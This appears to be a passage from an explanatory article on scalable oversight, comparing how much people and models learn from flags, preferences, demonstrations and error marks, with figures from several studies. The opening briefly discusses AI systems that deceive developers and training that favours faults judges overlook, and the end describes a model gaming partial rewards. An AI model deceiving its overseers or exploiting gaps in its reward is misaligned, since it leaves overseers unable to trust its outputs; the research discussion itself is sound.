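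Whether a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. A thumbs-down button is useful even if it catches only a third of a chatbot's bad restaurant tips. Wentworth is concerned with AI systems that could kill people on a large scale. He argues that if even one property of such a system is both hard to verify and necessary for survival, people can't safely leave the system's alignment to other AI systems. His examples include whether the system is deceiving its developers and whether it is building another AI system.

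Wentworth also makes a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page research proposals, many would look good to a reviewer, but only a tiny fraction of those would be good. With invented numbers, if $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ of them are correct, a randomly chosen promising proposal has a one in $2^{100}$ chance of being correct. Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to proposals by human researchers, however clever, and so must leave out what matters. Neither people nor AI systems pick proposals at random. Wentworth responded that human authors can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that led to a proposal, whereas a judge of an AI system's proposal may have only the text. The argument is strongest for systems that developers train to look good to judges, since this training can favour faults that judges overlook.

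Developers can sometimes avoid difficult checks by restricting what they accept. For example, many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to check that it is harmless. They offer a simple formatting language that is easier to check instead. Similarly, a developer could accept only summaries that quote the source for every claim.

Checking also requires knowledge that takes effort to acquire. In a discussion of AES, a widely used encryption method, one participant guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good method must withstand. There is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano nevertheless thought it obvious that good encryption methods are easier to recognise than to invent. If the guess is right, this may be true only for people who already know the attacks, which would limit how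 far untrained judges can supervise expert work.

### An experiment with 32 annotators

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared judging with producing in the same group of people. They recruited 32 university graduates, most of them full-time annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some annotators answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own final answer. At a third stage, annotators read two answers and two critiques of them before giving a final answer. The researchers assigned people to the stages at random, so the critics were no more expert than the people they criticised.

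The table gives the share of final answers that were correct. The last column is the result of a majority vote among five people who each answered alone.

| Questions | One person's answer | Critique of two answers | Critique of two critiques | Vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
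| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at every stage on every set. In mathematics, the critics scored 82.5%, well above the 66.4% they would have scored by following the two answers and breaking ties at random, so they were not just copying. However, they didn't save much time. In English, a critique took 17.0 minutes on average and an answer took 18.4, while in mathematics both took 14.6. Judging was more accurate than producing in this experiment but not much less work, and Leike's assumption is about the amount of work.

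Some of the gain comes from having more people work on each question. A critique of critiques uses five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and a final judgement), so Wen and colleagues compare it with a vote of five answers. It still leads by nearly nine points on mathematics, about two points on the civil-service questions (85.9% against 83.6%), and 1.6 points on the figure puzzles, or one question out of 64. A single critique uses only three pieces of work. It did slightly worse than the vote of five on Chinese reading and the figure puzzles, but slightly better on the other three sets.

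The experiment also doesn't test flagging on its own. The critics had to choose an answer themselves, and the two worked answers they saw could give them ideas for it as well as faults to find. A critic who saw that both answers were wrong but then chose another wrong option counted as a failure, and one who chose the right option might never have found the fault in a wrong answer.

Accuracy can differ widely between these cases, at least for AI models. When Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small language model, acted as the critic, it gave the correct answer 98.4% of the time after seeing two correct answers, 55.5% after seeing one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% after seeing two wrong ones. The human results are not broken down this way, so they can't show how often people recognised that both answers were wrong.

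Wen and colleagues also tested whether people can supervise work they could not do themselves. On harder questions, the same annotators working alone got 43.8% right in mathematics and 34.4% in English, while a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 63.3% and 65.6%. When the annotators critiqued pairs of the model's answers, they reached 68.8% and 67.2%, slightly better than the model and far better than they had done alone. When they critiqued a weaker model's answers, they beat that model by about seven points in both subjects. But the researchers had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the test left out the cases where a supervisor would have no correct answer to recognise.

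## What a learner gains from a flag, a preference and a demonstration

A model could learn more from people's fixes than from their flags, even if people flag outputs more reliably than they fix them, because a correct fix rules out far more possibilities than a correct flag. The size of the difference depends on the number of possibilities and on what the model would have written without help.

### Information in each response

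Information theory measures this in bits. A response that halves the number of equally likely possibilities carries one bit. Suppose there are 16 equally likely candidates for a summary, exactly one is right, and the judge never makes a mistake. A demonstration picks out the right one, which would otherwise take four halvings, so it carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A flag on one candidate ("not this one") leaves the other 15, so it carries

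$$\log_2 \frac{16}{15} \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

A learner that tried the 16 candidates one by one would receive 7.5 rejections on average before reaching the right one, since the right one is equally likely to be anywhere from first (no rejections) to last (15). A learner that drew at random every time, without excluding the candidates already rejected, would receive 15 on average.

If the judge passes the candidate instead, the learner gains the full 4 bits, but this happens only one time in 16. Averaged over both outcomes, a first verdict gives the learner about 0.34 bits.

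A preference has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only if each outcome rules out half the candidates. Suppose the candidates are the numbers 1 to 16 and the judge prefers whichever number is closer to the truth. Comparing 8 with 9 eliminates half of them, and three more such comparisons are enough to identify the answer. But if all wrong candidates are equally bad, and the judge tosses a coin between two wrong ones, a first comparison carries only 0.125 bits, which is less than a verdict on a single candidate.

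Rankings carry more information, though less than the number of pairs suggests. A ranking of nine InstructGPT outputs gives 36 pairs, but they carry at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits because many of the pairs follow from the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate judgements, the reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

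Error marking adds a location to the flag. If one word in a 20-word summary is wrong, marking it adds $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information. Suppose 1,000 words could plausibly fill each position. The learner has about 20,000 one-word changes to consider after a flag, and about 1,000 after a mark. Supplying the right word adds about 10 more bits.

In practice, candidates are rarely equally likely, so the information in a flag depends on the probability $p$ that the learner assigned to the candidate being right. Rejecting the candidate provides $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is 1/2 but only 0.0014 bits when $p$ is 1/1000. Experiments on language models fit this pattern. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model substantially more than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce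 wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

If the demonstrator is right only 70% of the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other 15 candidates, the demonstration carries 1.95 bits instead of 4. That is still almost six times as much as an average first verdict.

But the developer wants the right summary, and for that purpose verdicts can catch up. Suppose the learner gets sound verdicts on $k$ different candidates. It keeps the one that passes, or guesses among the untested ones if none has passed. It ends up with the right candidate with probability

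$$\frac{k+1}{16}$$

Eleven verdicts therefore give the learner a 75% chance of picking the right candidate, which beats a demonstrator who is right 70% of the time. Fourteen give it a 94% chance, which beats a demonstrator who is right 90% of the time. If writing a summary takes 30 minutes and judging one takes two minutes, a developer can collect 15 verdicts in the time it takes to get one demonstration, enough to identify the right candidate with certainty.

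This advantage disappears when there are many candidates. With 1,000 of them, the learner would need 700 verdicts to beat the demonstrator who is right 70% of the time.

It also disappears when the verdicts are unreliable. The judge from the earlier example catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A learner that keeps the first candidate this judge passes picks the right one only 19% of the time. Asking for a verdict on each of the 16 candidates doesn't help, because four or five wrong candidates will typically pass as well. More judges would help, as long as they didn't all make the same mistakes.

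### Three learning rules

A language model does not choose from a list of 16, so developers need rules for turning a flag, a preference or a demonstration into a change in the model.

The rule for demonstrations is maximum likelihood, which makes the demonstrated text as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

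where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the model has written "The drug halved" and gives the next word a 60% chance of being "deaths", 30% of being "admissions" and 10% of being "infections". Behind these probabilities are raw scores, called logits, and training works by changing them. A demonstration containing "admissions" pushes that word's logit up by an amount proportional to $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and pushes the other two down in proportion to 0.6 and 0.1. If the logits change by exactly these amounts, "admissions" rises from 30% to 59%. The push is strongest for words the model least expected. Had "admissions" started with a probability of one in 10,000, the upward push would have been 0.9999.

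*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

The rule for preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which InstructGPT applied to the scores of a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, does without a reward model and defines an output's score by how much more probable it has become since training began:

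$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) \right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. Because only the gap between the two scores counts, training can succeed by this measure while making the preferred output less probable. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the preferred output becomes half as probable as before while the rejected one becomes a tenth as probable, the predicted chance of the judge's choice rises from 50% to 83%. The lost probability goes to outputs the judge never saw.

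The rule for flags gives a flagged output a reward of −1 and makes it less probable. In the version that Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, study, the model writes answers to a prompt, ignores the ones that pass, and minimises

$$\sum_{y \text{ flagged}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities must add up to one, so anything a flagged word loses must go to other words. The flag doesn't determine which. Zhu and colleagues work out what happens instead. If the model wrote word $y$ in a flagged output, the change in each word's logit is proportional to

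$$\begin{cases} -\pi_y (1 - \pi_y) & \text{for the flagged word } y \\ +\pi_v \, \pi_y & \text{for every other word } v \end{cases}$$

In the drug example, flagging "deaths" lowers its logit by $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and raises the logits of "admissions" by $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and "infections" by $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. If the logits change by these amounts, "deaths" falls from 60% to 50%, "admissions" rises from 30% to 38%, and "infections" rises from 10% to 11%.

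The right word, "admissions", gained most, but only because the model already gave it three times the probability of "infections". If the two probabilities had been swapped, the same flag would have mostly pushed up "infections", which is as wrong as "deaths". If "admissions" had started at one in 10,000, the flag would have pushed it up by 0.00006 and the demonstration by 0.9999. Learning from flags therefore needs a model that already produces some good outputs, whereas a demonstration can teach the model something it would almost never have written.

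A flag on a whole output also penalises the words that were fine, such as "The" and "drug". The formula limits this damage, because a word the model was 99% sure of moves by only about 0.01. (Developers can also reward or penalise individual words.)

### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can improve without any reward for good outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts at each problem per round. One version learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. A third learned from both with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved in one try and within 256 tries.

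| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, learning from wrong answers alone gave nearly all the benefit of learning from both. Learning only from right answers helped about as much on the first try but made the model worse when it was allowed many tries, because the training concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found. The results on AIME 2025, a harder competition, are less clear. Learning from right answers helped slightly more on the first try, and the differences at 256 tries are two or three problems out of 30.

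The top row explains much of this success. Before any training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems when given 256 tries, so training could nearly always shift probability toward a right answer the model could already produce. A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which gets 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. With that mode switched off, learning from wrong answers alone brought the model to 94.0%, so here too the training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

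Even so, the method's performance declined after hundreds of training steps. A mixture that weighted right answers a tenth as much as wrong ones avoided this decline and matched the best first-try score on MATH. The team tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, so weaker models may benefit less.

A program rather than a human checked each of these answers, so the experiment shows what a learner can do with accurate flags, not whether people can supply them. Human flags could be considerably less accurate and still work, because reinforcement learning averages over many verdicts. If the judge who catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs replaced the program, a faulty answer would receive an average penalty of 0.7 and a sound one 0.1, so training would still favour sound answers. Averaging doesn't help with a kind of fault that the judge never notices,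 because the judge would flag answers with that fault no more often than sound ones, and training would not discourage them.

If a model never produces a good output, another source has to supply one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes a common strategy in which a stronger "teacher" model rewrites the answers flagged as wrong, and the learner trains on the corrected versions.

### Students who trained a cart and a car

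In a 2011 pilot study, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone asked 16 undergraduates to teach a program two simple tasks. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each student taught each task in two ways. For demonstrations, the student drove with the keyboard and the program learned to imitate. For feedback, the program drove while the student pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it.

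Demonstrations gave better results than feedback on both tasks, both in performance during teaching and in what the program could do afterwards. But the gap almost disappeared when Knox and colleagues compared only the students who were using each method second. Giving feedback seems to take practice, or at least familiarity with the task, whereas driving with a keyboard is much like playing a video game. In an earlier study with better-prepared teachers, performance during feedback came much closer to that of demonstrations.

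The study was too small for tests of statistical significance, and the order of teaching was badly unbalanced. In Cart Pole, 14 of the 16 students happened to give feedback first. The students could also reward good moves, so their feedback wasn't limited to flags.

Feedback should have worked unusually well in these tasks because they have so few moves. In Mountain Car, which has three, a demonstrated move carries 1.58 bits and a rejection 0.58. Cart Pole has only two, so a correct "not left" means "right" and carries as much information as a demonstration of that move. The demonstrators' advantage in Cart Pole must therefore have come from something other than the information in each signal. A plausible explanation is that a student who is demonstrating provides a move at every moment, while a student who is judging presses a key only occasionally.

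The researchers expected feedback to require less expertise because people can evaluate an action's consequences without knowing the best action. Their results made them doubt this, and they concluded that people should be able to do a new task themselves, or see someone else do it well, before they teach it through feedback. This is evidence against the idea that judges can easily supervise what they can't do, but only for people who are new to the task.

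Developers can also combine demonstrations with judgements. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007), in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, had a teacher demonstrate how to intercept a ball and then judge a simulated robot's attempts. The judgements raised the robot's success rate and efficiency above what it had achieved from the demonstrations alone. The teacher only had to evaluate the robot's performance, without guessing how the underlying program should change.

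### Learning from the moment a human takes over

When a safety driver grabs the controls of a self-driving car, the takeover flags what the car was doing, and the driver's next action demonstrates a fix. Suppose the driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. The flag is correct, but a car that imitated the fix would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

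*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns from the flag. The step just before a human takes over receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. Reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to the actions that led there. If each step into the future counts for 1% less than the one before, an action that reliably leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. The learner can therefore discover that the mistake came earlier than the penalized step. The human's corrective actions go into the training data as experience, but the learner does not have to copy them.

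The team says it chose this design because for many problems it is "easier to detect a mistake than it is to optimally correct it". They compared RLIF with several versions of DAgger, an established method that copies the corrections, on three simulated tasks, and varied the simulated expert's skill. A score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | Best version of DAgger | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers |
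|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 90 | 88 | 79 | 43 |
| | about 40 | 81 | 60 | 34 |
| | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 109 | 113 | 107 |
| | about 70 | 100 | 70 | 76 |
| | about 20 | 103 | 20 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 87 | 94 |
| | about 40 | 108 | 43 | 104 |
| | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 75 |

With a good expert, copying the corrections worked about as well as RLIF in the walking task. With a poor expert, the copier stayed poor in most cases, while RLIF far surpassed the expert. The last column shows that the timing of the takeovers usually mattered a great deal. In the hopping task, however, even random takeovers produced high scores, so not all of RLIF's success there can come from the expert's judgement.

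A theorem in the paper explains the pattern. Under the team's assumptions, the limit on how far a DAgger learner can fall short of the best possible behaviour depends on the expert's skill. For RLIF, the limit depends on either the expert's skill or the standard the expert uses to decide when to take over, whichever is better. An expert who performs the task poorly but judges well when to take over can therefore train a skilful robot.

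However, the simulations assumed that the experts had good judgement. Each simulated expert intervened 95% of the time when its own action was better than the robot's by some margin, according to a separate and usually much better measure of what counts as good. When Luo and colleagues made that measure worse, the learner got worse too. The experiment therefore shows that flags are the better signal if people detect mistakes better than they correct them, but it doesn't show that they do.

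RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success. At least for these tasks, a real person's sense of when to take over was good enough to learn from.

### Preferences and demonstrations in language models

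The most influential comparisons for language models come from OpenAI's work in 2020 and 2022. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its poster. These summaries served as the demonstrations. The team also paid workers to compare about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and used the results to train a reward model and then a summariser.

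Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on the demonstrations. But the preference-trained models tended to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

The test also favoured preferences in other ways. The demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had happened to write, while paid workers trained by the researchers spent thousands of hours on the preference judgements. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent the same amount of labour on high-quality demonstrations, which they couldn't afford. The preference-trained model had also learned from the demonstrations first, so its advantage shows what preferences add to demonstrations, not what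 they can do alone.

In the same project, the team asked workers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other people who compared the versions chose the edited one 84% of the time, so most of the edits were probably real improvements. However, the workers presumably changed only what they knew how to improve.

InstructGPT repeated the main result on a much wider range of tasks. About 73% of the time, judges preferred the final model to one of the same size trained only on demonstrations. This time paid contractors had written many of the demonstrations, which removes one objection, but they ranked outputs for more than twice as many prompts, so the amounts of labour still didn't match. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model is less likely to have learned only one team's tastes.

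Both projects show that people can improve a model by choosing between its outputs after it has learned what it can from the available demonstrations. Neither shows that a model learns more from a preference than from a demonstration that took the same amount of work.

### Noise in human preferences

If every comparison has a right answer and judges make mistakes independently, the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors implies that each judge is right about 84% of the time. Each preference then carries at most 0.36 bits of information instead of one.

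Much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the comparisons. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a human one. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which compared two summaries from the same well-trained model. After discussing the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time. As a model improves, more of the comparisons between its outputs will be hard, so preferences are likely to become noisier.

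Taking the majority vote of three workers instead of a single worker's vote raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually bought one vote per pair so that it could cover more pairs. It also found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

A more recent algorithm by Huang and colleagues tries to model the noise by estimating each judge's reliability from the votes. The judges in two public datasets have average reliability scores of 0.65 and 0.62, while someone guessing among the three possible responses (A, B or a tie) would score 0.33. Accounting for reliability raises the share of pairs treated as ties from about 12% to around 30% in both datasets, which suggests that simple averaging often produces a winner where there isn't a clear one.

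Training on preferences can improve a model, but noisy preferences can make it worse. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 36.9% before this training. Ordinary DPO on the first dataset raised it to 43.7%, and giving reliable votes more weight raised it to 46.6%. On the second dataset, ordinary DPO lowered the win rate to 35.0%, and with weighting it was 36.7%, still slightly below the original.

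Chatbot users are an even noisier source, since nobody checks their work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a simple model of users who see answers from two AI systems, A and B, and pick one. If a share $p$ of all people would prefer A's answer, a user picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta \left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1 (full attention). A user who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive to two systems of similar quality ($p = 0.6$, $\eta = 1$) or barely attentive to a system that is always better ($p = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$). The clicks alone can't distinguish these cases. Cai and Li therefore suggest that experts first judge a few dozen examples to establish how much better A really is, after which the developer can estimate each user's attentiveness and discard the careless ones.

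All these methods assume a real preference behind the noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes this assumption explicit, attributing wrong labels mostly to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, which flip a judge's true preference with a probability that depends on the pair's content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often there is no preference to recover. They draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent judges, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

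If they are right, collecting more votes from the same kinds of judges would make a biased result look more certain but no more accurate. Their finding also applies to verdicts that something is harmful, which are much closer to flags than preferences are, so asking a simpler question doesn't by itself remove this kind of noise.

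## Marking errors compared with correcting them

The most direct comparison of marking errors with correcting them comes from machine translation. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had the same people do both and trained a translation model on each kind of feedback. Marking took much less time and improved the model about as much. But the annotators agreed with each other less when marking errors than when correcting them, the opposite of what one would expect if people detected failures more reliably than they fixed them.

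### Ten annotators and 30 talks

The ten annotators were native German speakers with advanced English, and eight of them were studying translation or interpreting. They worked on machine translations of 30 TED talks from English into German. Each annotator corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for a further 100. The researchers showed 15 sentences repeatedly to check whether the annotators were consistent.

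Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is more than these measurements support. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have sped up the marking. Practice probably doesn't explain most of the gap in time, because clicking on a word is quicker than thinking of a replacement and typing it.

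The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| | Marking | Correcting | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Annotators' agreement with themselves | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the drop in agreement during marking. It could have made annotators careless by the time they started marking, but agreement recovered in the free choice, which came third, even though they chose to mark 62% of the sentences there.

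How the researchers calculated agreement may explain more. To put both tasks on one scale, they used only the share of words that an annotator marked or changed in each sentence. If one annotator marks the second word of a ten-word sentence and another marks the ninth, both shares are 10%, so they count as agreeing perfectly. The measure also penalises differences in strictness. An annotator who marks every error and one who marks only the worst errors will have a low alpha, even if they agree on which errors are the worst.

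In a later experiment, reported in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024), three professional translators marked errors in the same set of software texts. Alpha was 0.31 for the share of words marked and 0.47 for the individual words, so the 0.20 in the earlier study may understate how far annotators agreed about which words were wrong. But 0.47 is still well below the usual standard of 0.8, and the later experiment had no correcting task to compare it with.

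### Needless changes and surviving errors

Annotators left 26% of the sentences untouched when marking, but only 0.3% when correcting (three of 1,035). They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. The two sets of translations were of similar quality, so most of this difference must come from whether the annotators were marking or correcting.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute much of it to over-editing, which means changing a translation that was already accurate and fluent. For example, the model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The annotator replaced "dicker" with "dichten", the usual German word for a dense forest, but also replaced "Es war" ("It was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um", which means the same. If several annotators make needless changes to the same sentences, their alpha rises, so the higher agreement on corrections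 is not evidence that the corrections were necessary.

Annotators who mark errors have less opportunity to over-edit, because they can't rewrite anything. But they also can't mark omissions, such as the word "ordinarily", which the model left out of one sentence, or show that two words should swap places. When annotators could choose, their most common policy was to correct sentences with missing or misplaced words and mark sentences with wrong words. Some of the sentences they left untouched while marking must therefore have contained faults. Nobody checked how many, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from needless corrections and how much from faults that annotators missed or couldn't mark.

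Some errors survived correction. One speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today," meaning the oceans of the present day. In the model's output, "today" described when the speaker was looking, and the annotator's version says that the speaker studies the oceans' chemistry every day. In another sentence, the model wrote the program name cadnano as "Caboano", and the annotator left it. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which each player passes on the previous player's mistake. Annotators tend to leave a mistake in when it doesn't make the sentence less fluent and the sentence also contains a more obvious error.

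The expert writers in Flower's experiment rewrote whole passages, which removed faults they hadn't noticed. A translator who makes local corrections keeps most of the original wording, along with any error that reads smoothly.

Neither task could reveal faults that depended on missing context. For example, a woman said "I am a nomadic artist", and the model translated "artist" with the masculine German word. The annotators couldn't see the video, so they had no reason to object.

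### Rewards for single words

With error marks, a developer can penalise the wrong words in an output without penalising the rest. Kreutzer and colleagues trained their model to maximise

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each word of its own translation, and $\delta_t$ is +0.5 for a word the annotator accepted and −0.5 for a word the annotator marked.

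In the drug summary, "The", "drug" and "halved" would each receive +0.5, and "deaths" would receive −0.5. Suppose again that the model gave "deaths" a 60% chance, "admissions" 30% and "infections" 10%. The penalty lowers the logit of "deaths" in proportion to $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and raises the logits of "admissions" and "infections" in proportion to 0.15 and 0.05. If the logits change by these amounts, "deaths" falls to 52% and "admissions" rises to 37%.

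The rule makes missed errors more harmful. If the annotator overlooks "deaths", the word receives +0.5 like the others, and the model becomes more likely to write it again.

The researchers trained the model on about 1,000 sentences of each kind, then tested it on other sentences from the talks. BLEU and METEOR both measure how closely a translation matches a human one, but METEOR allows more variation in word choice.

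| Training | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks (+0.5 and −0.5) | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Marks (+1 and 0) | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One score per sentence, from marks | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Marks and corrections did equally well on BLEU, and corrections did slightly better on METEOR. But collecting all the marks took about as long as collecting a fifth of the corrections, so comparing those amounts is fairest for a developer with a fixed budget. In that comparison, marks did better on BLEU and tied on METEOR. Three bilingual raters also compared a sample of translations with those of the untrained model. After training on marks, they preferred the new translation 43% of the time and the old one 36%. After training on corrections,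 the figures were 49% and 35%.

Random marks helped less than human ones, so the annotators' choices carried some information. But the random marks covered half of all words, more than the annotators marked. A better control would have moved each annotator's marks to random places in the same sentence.

For the last two rows, the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that the annotator had marked or changed. This discards where the marks were and what the corrections were, yet BLEU barely changed. Most of the gain therefore can't depend on knowing which words were wrong or what should have replaced them. The model may have improved mainly because it trained on TED talks, since its earlier training was on more general text.

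The translation model was also an old, small recurrent network that made mistakes as crude as "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara", roughly "He died 63 percent of the Hazara population". Current language models make fewer and subtler mistakes, so annotators would probably miss a larger share of them, and more of the annotators' marks would be false alarms.

### Who makes the correction?

Marking saves less labour if somebody still has to correct the text. A mark might help that person find the right place, but the evidence is weak. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw plain text, and others saw text with suspect words highlighted. The highlights came from a model trained on human error annotations, from the translation system's own uncertainty, or from earlier edits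 by three other professionals, at least two of whom had changed the highlighted word.

None of the highlights made editing consistently faster. Of the translators who saw highlights, two thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts (up to twice as slow), and two thirds were faster on social media posts (up to three times as fast). Differences between individual translators mattered more than the kind of highlight. Careful editors may have to read the whole text anyway, which could explain why highlights didn't consistently save time.

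Marks can help an AI system more. Berger and colleagues asked Llama 13B, a fairly weak language model, to correct its own translations, and gave it five examples of similar corrections. It changed 15% of the words that professionals had marked as wrong when it was shown the marks, and only 7% when it wasn't. In a sample of 100 sentences, three of the researchers judged its corrections right 67% of the time with marks and 32% without. These were the sentences where the model had changed the largest number of marked words, so the success rate over all sentences could well be lower.

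GPT-3.5, a stronger model, benefited much less. It changed 77% of the marked words when it wasn't given the marks and 78% when it was. The marks did reduce its changes to the good, unmarked words from 16% to 14%. A model that can already find its own errors gains little when a person marks the same ones. For current models, marks are probably most useful on faults that the model doesn't detect.

### Marked passages in longer answers

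In longer texts, people agree more about whether a passage has a fault than about exactly where the fault begins and ends. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had crowd workers mark faults in answers of a few sentences. Two workers agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of clauses, whether a sentence had a factual error for 92% of sentences, and whether an answer was missing information for 85% of answers. Their agreement on the exact boundaries of a fault was low.

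These percentages don't correct for chance. About 75% of the answers were incomplete, so two workers flagging answers at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. On that assumption, 85% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.6. That is still much higher than the 0.20 for marked translations, but the workers had advantages that the translators lacked. They had source passages to check each claim against and a human-written answer for comparison, and the team had selected 15 of them from about 70 applications.

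Wu and colleagues used the marks to train three reward models, one for each kind of fault, and then used these to train a small model. Marking an answer took about six minutes, as did ranking four answers by preference, while writing one took about 15 minutes. Judges preferred the model trained on marks in 30.5% of comparisons and the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. The model trained on marks also made fewer factual errors than one trained only on human-written answers. However, the workers had also corrected the answers, and the team used these corrections to train the reward model for missing information, so the result is not evidence for marks alone.

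Marking only one kind of fault can encourage another. When the team removed the reward model for irrelevance, the answers grew from about 102 words to 179, because the model copied large parts of the source passages. When they removed the one for factual errors, the model gave short, direct answers and made more things up.

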